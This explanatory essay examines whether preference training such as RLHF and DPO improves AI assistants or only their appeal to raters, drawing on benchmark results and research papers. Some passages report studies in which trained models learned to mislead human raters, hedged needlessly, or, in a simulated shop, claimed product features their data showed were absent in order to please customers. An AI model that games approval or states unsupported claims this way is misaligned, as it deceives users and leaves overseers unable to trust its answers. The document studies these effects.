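# Does preference training make AI assistants better, or only more appealing to raters?

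## What is preference training, and what would count as a real improvement?

Preference training trains an AI assistant on judgments of which of two answers is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, launched in 2022, and which Anthropic, Meta and others have used for their own assistants. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), appeared in 2023. Both make a language model more likely to give the kind of answer that raters pick. A rater here is anyone whose judgment developers use, such as a paid crowd worker, a specialist, or a user who clicks on the reply they like.

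Raters tend to like the results of preference training, but it is harder to tell whether the answers are better. A rater may pick an answer because it is correct and useful, or because it is long, neatly laid out and confidently worded. Training can strengthen all of these qualities at once, so the question is how much it strengthens each one, and on which tasks.

### From text predictor to assistant

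Developers begin with a base model, a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It has learned a lot from that text but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, as Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, because a question can plausibly be followed by more questions.

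Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model the habit of answering. Developers gather prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. The model now replies "Paris". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 prompts for this step in InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon's openly documented recipe of September 2026 used nine million examples. But each example gives the model only one answer to copy, without showing what would have been better or worse.

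In preference training, a rater reads a prompt and two or more answers, then picks the best or ranks them, which is much easier than writing a good answer from scratch. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The labellers hadn't written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted. Lambert points out that the winning answer may still be wrong, because it is only better than the alternatives shown.

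Often no person compares the answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the developers of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, created 125,000 of its preference pairs by labeling a large model's answer as preferred and a much smaller model's as rejected. The labels rest on the assumption that the larger model wrote the better answer.

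### From comparisons to a reward

In classic RLHF, developers next build a reward model. They take a language model, usually the fine-tuned one, and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number r, the score of an answer. They then fit the scores to the raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in score into a probability of being preferred:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

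If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences enter the formula, so adding ten points to every answer would not change these probabilities. The score therefore has no zero point that separates good answers from bad ones.

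With the reward model in place, the assistant writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The aim is to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is the assistant's answer, and E is the average over many prompts and answers. The symbol π stands for the probabilities that the assistant in training gives to possible answers, and π₀ for those given by a frozen copy of the model as it was after SFT. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log(π/π₀) over the answers that the assistant now writes, and it is zero when nothing has changed. The number β sets how heavily this change is penalized.

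The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was fitted on. It also keeps the assistant from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They also show that, at the optimum, each answer's old probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. So if two answers differ by one point of reward, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. With β at 0.1, a reward model that overrates bulleted lists by one point would produce an assistant that writes almost nothing else. Overoptimisation means training so hard against an imperfect reward that quality falls while the reward keeps rising.

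DPO gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned their solution around, so that the reward of an answer equals β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, and it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on each pair, with A the preferred answer and B the rejected one:

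loss = −log σ( β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)] )

Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of A relative to B, each measured against the SFT model.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced as a final training stage, replaces raters with a program. The program checks whether the final answer matches a key or the code passes its tests, and the result is the reward, so RLVR works only on tasks a program can check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, reports that developers now often skip preference tuning entirely for reasoning and agent work, and argues that it shapes taste well and correctness poorly. Chang and colleagues kept preference tuning but put it last of eight stages, because they considered its reward the easiest to game and wanted to optimize against it for the shortest time.

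### Reward, approval and quality

When people loosely call a model "better", they conflate training reward, approval and quality. The training reward is the number that the optimiser increases. Approval means that real raters judge an answer favourably, with whatever time and knowledge they have. Quality is how well the answer serves its purpose, measured by something other than the approval used in training. For a factual question, quality mostly means being correct.

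Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the gaps between training reward, raters' approval and correctness. In their programming task, the reward was based on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, chosen to mimic how people check code. That reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as one rater's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). Correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. After RLHF, approval rose by between 6.0 and 14.3 points across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed.

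For some requests, a more appealing answer is nearly the same thing as a better one. Lambert contrasts a question about who is president, which has a right answer, with a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, which has none. If readers enjoy the poem, it has mostly succeeded. He also argues that style helps convey information, so a clearer layout can be a real improvement. That seems right, but it needs to be shown in each case, for instance by testing whether readers understand more from the answer with the clearer layout.

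Readers cannot make these distinctions from the usual headline figure, the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which one model's answer beats another's. A new model could win 60% of the time because it is right more often and raters notice, because it is right just as often as before but more persuasive, or because it is right slightly less often but much more persuasive. When the judge is a language model, as on many popular benchmarks, the win rate is not even direct evidence of human approval.

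*Olmo 3* (2025) reports scores for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct after each stage of training, and the scores diverge in this way.

| Measure | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate from a judge model, corrected for length) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| IFEval (instructions that a program can check) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| MATH (problems with an answer key) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |

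Win rate rose sharply under DPO and fell under RLVR, while the mathematics score rose at every stage and was clearly highest in the final model. The IFEval score hardly changed, and most of that change could be noise, since Lambert gives a standard deviation of 0.88 points for repeated runs of the test on reasoning models. The 12-point rise in mathematics under DPO is a real gain in quality from preference training. However, it is weak evidence that training on human approval improves quality, because so many of the preference pairs came from matching a large model's response with a small model's.

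### Four kinds of test

Blind preference tests are the most direct measure of approval. Raters see answers from two models without knowing which is which, and choose the one they prefer. The prompts can be ones that people really send, and for open-ended requests there may be no other practical test. But these tests miss any fault that raters don't notice in the time they have. The training data misses the same faults, so a model that has learned to exploit a common weakness in raters' judgment scores higher for it. Bringing in new raters helps only a little. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers who had produced no training data had much the same preferences as those who had. This rules out a model fitted to the quirks of a few individuals, but the model could still have learned to exploit errors that most people make.

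Benchmarks with answer keys don't depend on raters' taste, but they cover only part of what people ask assistants to do. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted their customers' prompts, classification and question answering made up about 18%, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Answers can also leak into training data. Chang and colleagues removed 4,187 examples from their fine-tuning mix because they overlapped, or might have overlapped, with test questions. A correct answer can also be marked wrong because of its format. Lambert warns that changes in prompt formatting can take a score from 60% to nearly zero. This is a particular risk when one of the models being compared has never learned to answer in the expected format.

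Experts with enough time can judge open-ended work that has no answer key, and can catch errors that a hurried rater misses. Wen and colleagues treat untimed expert judgment as the closest thing to what developers want, but too expensive to train on at scale. In their reading task, raters had three minutes for a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens, while the answer key came from three to five people with no time limit. Cost keeps expert samples small. Experts are also still raters, so they may favor a fluent answer, and they don't see what people go on to do with the text.

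That last part requires studying outcomes in use, such as whether the program ran and whether the person finished the job sooner or made fewer mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues ran into the need for such a study when they asked labellers to mark potentially harmful outputs, then gave up because the labellers had to speculate too much about how people would use the text. Outcome studies are slow, and their results depend on the user's skill and on the product around the model. They can also record a success when the user never discovered an error. Counting how many users come back is no substitute, because it also measures approval.

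### The right baseline

Any of these tests can mislead if the comparison is with the wrong model. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) scored a 13-billion-parameter model at each stage of training. The base model scored 32.7 on both safety and truthfulness. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised these scores to 91.8 and 56.6, and the best version after preference training scored 91.8 and 71.5. Someone who compared only the final model with the base model would credit preference training with gains of about 59 points in safety and 39 in truthfulness, when it added nothing to safety and about 15 points to truthfulness.

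Comparing against the wrong baseline can make a loss look like a gain. When Ivison and colleagues trained the same SFT model on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models, its safety score was 58.1, which was 25 points higher than the base model's but 34 points lower than the SFT model's before this training. Its instruction-following score rose from 44.2 to 50.7.

An older or rival product is no safer as a baseline, because too much else differs. Rufus-Air and GLM-4.5-Air, for example, share a base model but differ in all the training that followed. Chang and colleagues tested Rufus-Air just before and after its RLHF stage on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark with a judge model. Its win rate rose 14.4 points, from 38.6 to 53.0, while the other benchmarks they monitored during that stage moved by 1.3 points at most. GLM-4.5-Air's win rate was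 60.3, so comparing only the two finished models might suggest that Amazon's preference training had hurt Rufus-Air's writing. The before-and-after comparison isolates the effect of the RLHF stage, but it doesn't show whether the stories got better or only matched the judge model's preferences more closely.

A fair test therefore compares the model after preference training with the same model immediately before it. In the classic pipeline, the earlier model is the SFT model. Where other stages come in between, as in Rufus-Air, it is the last checkpoint before the preference stage. A stricter control would give the SFT model an equal amount of extra training on the preferred answers alone, to separate the effect of comparing answers from the effect of seeing more good ones. *Represented but misread* (2026) notes that the developers of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus released a checkpoint after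 each stage, so outsiders can run such comparisons on those models. The makers of ChatGPT and Claude have not published the full details of their training, and outsiders who compare one release with the next see the effects of preference training mixed with those of every other change.

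## Do preference-trained models follow instructions better?

Preference-trained models generally do follow instructions better. How much better they follow them depends on whose preferences they were trained on, and on whether the test checks that the model did what the instruction asked or only that a judge liked the answer. The first large body of evidence came from InstructGPT in 2022.

### InstructGPT

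Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, and hired about 40 contractors as labellers to supply the training data and later judge the results. They trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The test prompts came from customers who had not contributed to the training data. Labellers compared each model's answers with those of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that had gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only.

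By this measure, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did better than the original GPT-3, a model over 100 times its size. Much of that gap is due to base models being poorly suited to following instructions. One example prompt, written in French, was a request for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with more story prompts, while the largest InstructGPT wrote the story.

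Labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompts were preceded by a text meant to make it follow instructions, the best that two researchers found after searching for an hour each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model 73% of the time, and this comparison isolates the effect of preference training. We would expect a figure below 71%, because labellers otherwise ranked the supervised model above GPT-3 with the added text, but the margins of error overlap.

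Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had already made the model much better at following instructions before preference training. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two collections of academic language tasks, using about a million examples from each. The resulting models won only 27% and 30% of comparisons with the SFT model, which was trained on about 13,000 prompts like those customers sent.

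The labellers who judged InstructGPT had also supplied its training data, but a second group, which had supplied none and had not been screened, shared their preferences. The team also split the original labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the left-out group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Two labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

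Labellers also answered narrower questions, such as whether the answer attempted the right task and whether it kept to an explicit limit like "two paragraphs or less". InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on both. These judgements are more informative than an overall preference, because an appealing style is less likely to sway a labeller's answer to a yes-or-no question about a limit. But InstructGPT often failed to follow all the constraints when a prompt contained several. It also sometimes hedged needlessly. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect they caused the hedging by telling labellers to reward epistemic humility.

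### The alignment tax

RLHF also made the model worse at some things. Scores fell below GPT-3's on SQuAD and DROP (two reading-comprehension tests), on HellaSwag (a test of common sense) and on French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called such losses an "alignment tax", a price in ability paid for better behavior. Their remedy was to keep training on ordinary text during RLHF, by adding a third term to the objective:

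maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ · E[log π(z)]

Here z is a passage from the original pretraining data, and γ sets the weight on predicting it during training. Adding this term reduced the drop in scores on every test, and on HellaSwag the model overtook GPT-3, with little change in labellers' preferences. It still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. The simpler option of raising β, which holds the model closer to its starting point, greatly reduced reward and never fully recovered the lost scores on DROP and SQuAD.

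Later work found that the tax varies widely. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) had Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five answers to each prompt. They used a ranking model to pick the best and worst answers, then trained Llama on these pairs with DPO. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0 to 40.3, while its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, fell from 68.7 to 49.8. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, hardly changed. But the same procedure left Mistral-7B-Instruct's GSM8K score almost unchanged, at about 40.

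One possible cause is that the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can widen the gap while making both answers less likely. In mathematics, a right and a wrong solution may differ by a single token, as "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5" do, so lowering the probability of the wrong one can also lower that of the right one. Adding a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer should help. ORPO, which includes such a term, lowered the Llama model's GSM8K score by 4 points, compared with 19 for DPO. Meng and colleagues also mention mismatched chat templates as a possible cause, in which case part of the drop would come from the test format.

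### Gains and losses by skill

Comparing a single pair of models can't separate the effects of preference training in general from those of one dataset. Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model with 14 different preference datasets. Four of them illustrate the range.

| Preference data | Who judged | Knowledge | Reasoning | Coding | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
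| None (SFT model) | – | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 44.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Human annotators | 54.7 | 46.0 | 43.6 | 45.4 |
| HelpSteer | Human annotators | 55.2 | 48.2 | 46.5 | 45.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Volunteers on the site | 55.7 | 50.4 | 37.7 | 50.7 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 55.3 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 52.8 |

Knowledge scores stayed within a point of the SFT model's for all 14 datasets. Instruction following improved most with UltraFeedback, by 8.6 points. Among the human-labelled datasets, only the Chatbot Arena votes changed it by much more than a point, and the 2024 Arena votes lowered coding scores by 7.4 points. The datasets also differ in size, prompts and candidate answers, so the results don't isolate the effect of using human rather than AI judges. But they do cast doubt on the idea that training on any set of human preferences will make a model more capable.

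The choice of algorithm mattered less. When both were trained on the same UltraFeedback data, PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used for InstructGPT) scored 54.4 on instruction following and DPO scored 52.8. Across five datasets, PPO's overall average was 0.7 points higher than DPO's.

Ivison and colleagues averaged three tests to get the last column of the table, and only one of them, IFEval, directly measures whether a model follows instructions. The other two are AlpacaEval win rates, in which GPT-4 is the judge. GPT-4 also supplied UltraFeedback's preferences, so a model trained on UltraFeedback has been trained to give answers GPT-4 prefers, which could inflate its win rates.

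### Separating compliance from polish

IFEval's instructions include "write in more than 400 words", and an answer passes only if it meets every constraint in the prompt. A program checks the answers, and tone and layout don't affect the result unless the prompt specifies them, so a model can't raise its score by sounding more helpful. The test also doesn't measure the quality of what the model writes.

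When Ivison and colleagues kept training their best PPO model for three passes through the prompts, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge, kept rising. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, peaked halfway through the first pass and then fell. Its score on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, peaked at the end of that pass and then fell too. A rising win rate with an AI judge while instruction-following declines is a sign of overoptimisation.

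*Olmo 3* reports both measures across the stages of a modern training recipe. The family includes Instruct models, which answer directly, and Think models, which write out long reasoning first. The table shows their AlpacaEval 2 win rates and their scores on IFBench, a checkable test like IFEval but with kinds of constraint that were not in the models' training. The last stage combined rewards from programs with an AI judge's scores for general chat.

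| Model | AlpacaEval 2: SFT | DPO | Final | IFBench: SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
| Instruct 32B | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| Think 7B | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| Think 32B | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 68.1 |

DPO raised the win rate of all four models. It also raised compliance in the two Instruct models, by nearly 7 points in the larger one, but lowered it slightly in the two Think models. The two measures diverged most in the 32-billion-parameter Think model. DPO raised its win rate by 9.5 points and slightly lowered its IFBench score. The final stage then erased the win-rate gain but almost doubled the IFBench score, by far the largest gain in instruction following. The win rate alone would not have shown this improvement, which is less surprising given that the final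 stage rewarded the model for meeting checkable constraints.

The preference data may explain why DPO helped one family and not the other. For the Think models, the team labelled pairs by model size alone. For the Instruct models, they added pairs chosen by GPT-4.1. In a trial on a 7-billion-parameter model, the size-based pairs alone lowered IFEval from 83.2 to 78.6, and adding the GPT-4.1 pairs brought it back to 83.0. Perhaps GPT-4.1 detected broken constraints, which size-based labels don't account for. But size-based pairs have raised IFEval elsewhere, so this can't be the full explanation.

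Checkable rewards can be overdone too. When the Olmo team ran reinforcement learning on IFEval-style prompts alone, AlpacaEval 2 scores fell as IFEval scores rose. Mixing in other tasks, including chat scored by an AI judge, kept both scores high. A model can meet a word limit with a poor answer, so training also has to reward answer quality.

### Learning from the difference between two answers

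The Olmo team also ran the stricter control for preference training, giving a 7-billion-parameter SFT model extra training on the preferred answers alone. These answers came from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. The extra training lowered the model's average across ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, and its score fell on all ten. The team also used DPO to train the SFT model to prefer the same answers to ones from Qwen3 0.6B, a far weaker model, and this raised the average to 72.9.

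DPO also prepared the model for later training with RLVR. After 1,000 steps of RLVR, a model that started from SFT averaged 71.9, and one that had gone through DPO first averaged 74.1. Each was run only once, and none of the advantage was in instruction following, as measured by IFEval, where the two models scored the same.

Strangely, the same answers hurt a model when it is trained to copy them but help when each is one half of a pair. To explain this, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that what a model learns from a pair depends mainly on the difference in quality between the answers (the "delta"), so a model can improve by training on pairs in which neither answer is better than its own.

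Their simplest experiment counted bold section headers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. After SFT on answers with three headers, it wrote 4.4, as one would expect from imitation. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headers beat an answer with two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a header. When the team reversed the pairs so that two headers beat three, the count dropped to 1.1, and when both answers had three, it stayed at about 6. The model had learned from the original pairs to write more headers, and it wrote far more than any answer in the data contained.

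Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. The student is a vector θ that labels an input x as 1 with probability σ(θ·x). Two teachers, θ_c and θ_r, give each input a label of 0 or 1, and training pushes the student towards the first teacher's label y_c and away from the second's label y_r. The student's own prediction cancels out of the gradient, which leaves

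update ∝ (y_c − y_r) x

If the teachers agree, nothing happens, so mistakes that they share do no harm. Averaged over inputs from a symmetric Gaussian distribution, the update points along the difference between the two teachers' directions. Let θ* be the correct vector. The part of that difference that points along θ* is then

cos(θ_c, θ*) − cos(θ_r, θ*)

This is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate than the second, even if the student is already better than both. The rest of the update is noise from the teachers' individual errors. In high dimensions, that noise is mostly unrelated to the student's own errors, so the student improves for a while, but training for too long also fits the noise.

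Preference training can improve a model's instruction following even when the preferred answers come from a weaker model. Geng and colleagues showed this at a realistic scale by training the 8-billion-parameter SFT model from Tülu 3 to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 71.3 to 78.6, although the 3-billion model scored only 64.0. Training on Tülu 3's own preference data, which relied on much larger models and on GPT-4o as judge, gave a slightly higher IFEval score of 80.4. Across 11 benchmarks, the model's average rose from 57.2 to 63.4 with the Qwen answers, slightly above the 63.0 it reached with Tülu 3's data.

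A gap in quality between the preferred and rejected answers isn't always enough. When the preferred answers came from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, training made the student worse, possibly because it made answers better than the student's own less likely. The Olmo team had a related problem when they updated an older recipe with stronger models. Both answers in each pair were now good, and the results were no better than with the old data until the team deliberately added weak answers to reject.

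None of this requires human raters. In Geng and colleagues' data, an AI judge preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of pairs. The experiments therefore show how much contrastive training can achieve when the better answer is usually the one marked as preferred. They don't show whether human raters mark the better answer. The header experiment suggests that this matters because, if raters consistently favor a surface cue, training can amplify it well beyond what any of them would have liked.

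### Does the training add abilities or bring them out?

In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model called LIMA on only 1,000 examples and proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If this also applies to preference training, a model that follows instructions better has become easier to use without becoming more capable.

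Several of the results above are consistent with the view that preference training draws out abilities a model already has. Spending an hour searching for a better GPT-3 prompt closed part of the gap with InstructGPT. Training on fourteen preference datasets left models' knowledge unchanged. InstructGPT also followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data, but GPT-3 could do these tasks too with more careful prompting.

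The clearest support comes from an experiment by Ivison and colleagues that involved no further training. They sampled 16 answers to each question from the SFT model and used a reward model to choose one. Accuracy rose from 46.0 to 67.0 on GSM8K and from 43.4 to 51.0 on IFEval, using only answers the SFT model could already produce. PPO training with the same reward model raised GSM8K accuracy to 58.0 with a single answer per question, so training achieved about half the gain that came from choosing among 16.

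The Olmo team argue that their DPO stage did more than make the model choose its good answers more reliably. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition for high-school students. If DPO only made the model more reliable, pass@1 should rise while pass@32 stayed about the same, but pass@32 rose too. This counts against the hypothesis that preference training adds no new abilities, but it doesn't refute it, since an ability that surfaces once in a thousand attempts would rarely show up in 32. The baseline was also an SFT model, so the test can't show what the base model could do. And because the preferred answers came from a stronger model, Qwen3, any new ability may have come from that model and owed little to the preferences themselves.

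The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 7.2 on the 2025 AIME problems after SFT and 20.4 after DPO. At least some of that gain was probably the return of an ability that the Instruct model's own SFT had suppressed, rather than a new skill. The team had built the model on the Think model's SFT checkpoint, which scored 57.6 on the same problems when it could reason at length.

Even if the hypothesis is largely right, making an ability easier to use improves quality, because quality depends on the answer the user gets. Few customers would spend an hour searching for the right prefix, as OpenAI's researchers did. Someone with a mathematics question could ask for 16 solutions, but would still need a way to tell which was correct.

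## Do they become more truthful?

Preference training makes models more truthful in some ways and less in others. Preference-trained models repeat fewer common misconceptions, but they often state more false facts per answer, largely because their answers are longer. Their confidence matches their accuracy less closely than a base model's does, and they seldom decline a question they can't answer unless someone tells them to.

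### Common misconceptions

The usual test is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods. One question is whether coughing can stop a heart attack. A model trained to predict text may repeat this myth because it is common in the training text. The grader records whether each answer is true and whether it is informative, because "I have no comment" counts as true but is not informative.

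Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The table gives their automatic scores, in per cent, for the 175-billion-parameter models. For the two right-hand columns, the prompt also included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless the model was completely certain.

| Model | True | True and informative | True, told to decline if unsure | True and informative, told to decline if unsure |
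|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4 | 25.1 | 43.8 | 24.2 |
| SFT | 51.5 | 27.1 | 85.2 | 20.6 |
| RLHF | 75.5 | 75.2 | 94.4 | 58.8 |
| RLHF with pretraining text mixed in | 71.2 | 68.9 | 61.0 | 31.5 |

With the ordinary prompt, supervised fine-tuning nearly doubled the share of true answers, but almost half of those were uninformative. RLHF raised the share that were both true and informative from 27% to about 70%, a large gain over the right baseline. Human evaluators' ratings improved less. The team describe that improvement as small but significant, and the smallest model trained with pretraining text did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

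Other teams have found gains too. Ivison and colleagues measured their 15-point rise in truthfulness on this benchmark, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, cite RLHF and DPO among the methods that reduce conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The choice of scoring method can reverse the result, though. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, scored a Llama 2 model's answers with BLEU and ROUGE, which both measure how closely the wording matches reference answers. DPO cut the BLEU score from 0.37 to 0.03 but raised the ROUGE score from 0.20 to 0.54. The team thinks the scores moved in opposite directions because the answers were longer after DPO.

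Popular myths are probably the easiest falsehoods for preference training to remove. Many raters know that coughing won't stop a heart attack, or can find out in a minute, so their choices favor the accurate answer. A rater is much less likely to catch a wrong date in a minor actor's biography.

TruthfulQA has two limitations. Its designers picked some of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, which is unfair to GPT-3, but InstructGPT's advantage shrank by only a couple of points on the remaining questions. The more serious limitation is the test's narrow scope. A model can score well by rejecting anything that sounds like folklore and still make up a person's date of birth. It may also accept other kinds of false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state,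 and only later added that there was no hard evidence for this.

### Invented facts

Ouyang and colleagues found that on tasks where the model must use only the text in the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT invented content 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Their labellers could check such answers against the source. But GPT-3 is the base model, so supervised fine-tuning may account for part of the drop.

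Answers from memory are harder. Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining will usually produce a model that invents things, even if every statement in its training text is true. Their argument turns the model into a classifier. Mix valid statements with an equal number of random plausible errors, and call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

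rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that threshold. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. No pattern predicts a person's birthday, so the classifier does badly on birthdays it hasn't seen, and the model must often state false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Preference training therefore starts with a model that already makes up facts, and it could make these errors more or less frequent.

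Lin and colleagues tracked truthfulness through each stage of training. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers, then ran ordinary DPO, with the fine-tuned model judging its own answers. To measure accuracy, they had each model write 183 short biographies. An automatic tool, FActScore, split these into single claims and checked each one.

| Model | Correct facts per biography | False facts per biography | Share correct (%) |
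|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, shown five examples | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1 |
| After SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 |
| After SFT and ordinary DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3 |
| Llama 2 Chat (Meta's own assistant) | 23.4 | 43.6 | 33.2 |

A GPT-4 judge preferred the DPO model's answers to the SFT model's in 72.9% of comparisons on general instructions. The DPO model's biographies contained 31% more false facts than the SFT model's, but they also contained 17% more correct ones and were 22% longer, so the share of facts that were correct fell by only 2.4 points. On two other sets of factual prompts, that share rose by 3.0 points on one and fell by 1.5 on the other, while the number of false facts rose on both. Ordinary DPO mostly made the model say more, at about the same poor level of reliability. That still leaves readers worse off if they want a biography without mistakes. Supervised fine-tuning had already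 lowered the share of correct facts by 8.4 points, a larger drop than DPO caused.

No person chose between answers in that DPO run, but Llama 2 Chat was trained with RLHF. It beat the DPO model in 66.2% of comparisons, yet stated more false facts than any other model in the table. Meta's fine-tuning data also differed, so RLHF may not have caused all of those errors.

Preference training can make a model less truthful even when the preferred answers are more accurate. In a pilot study with a 7-billion-parameter model, Lin and colleagues let the base model look things up, which raised the share of correct facts in its biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then used DPO to train a model that couldn't look things up to prefer these biographies to unaided ones. Its share of correct facts fell from 35.7% to 23.5%. The preferred biographies were full of details the model didn't know, and it apparently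 learned to supply such details. When the team instead ranked the model's own unaided answers by accuracy, DPO raised the share to 41.6%.

The damage can be far greater when raters can't check a claim at all. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated shop where the assistant has a table of product features and the customer sees only the price. They compared small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The customer always asked for a particular feature, and the researchers varied whether the table showed that the cheapest product had it, showed that it didn't, or left the entry blank. The figures below are for Llama-3-8B.

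| What the assistant's data showed | Claimed the feature was there, before RLHF (%) | After RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Unknown | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

The model hadn't simply lost track of the facts. Liang and colleagues also put the question to it in multiple-choice form and took the probability p it gave to the statement as its internal belief. Their "Bullshit Index" is

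1 − |correlation between p and the claim the model makes|

"Machine Bullshit" measures how closely a model's claims follow its beliefs, using a "Bullshit Index" that is 0 when they match exactly and 1 when they are unrelated. After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285, and the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating passed 80%.

The shop is close to a worst case, since the training rewarded good news and the customer couldn't check it. On 2,400 more varied scenarios, the same training increased unverified claims by 9.4%, compared with 55.6% in the shop. An AI judge did this scoring, and people given the same labelling task agreed with each other only slightly more than chance. The study is good evidence that rewarding satisfaction can lead a model to make claims that its information doesn't support, but much weaker evidence of how often commercial assistants do this.

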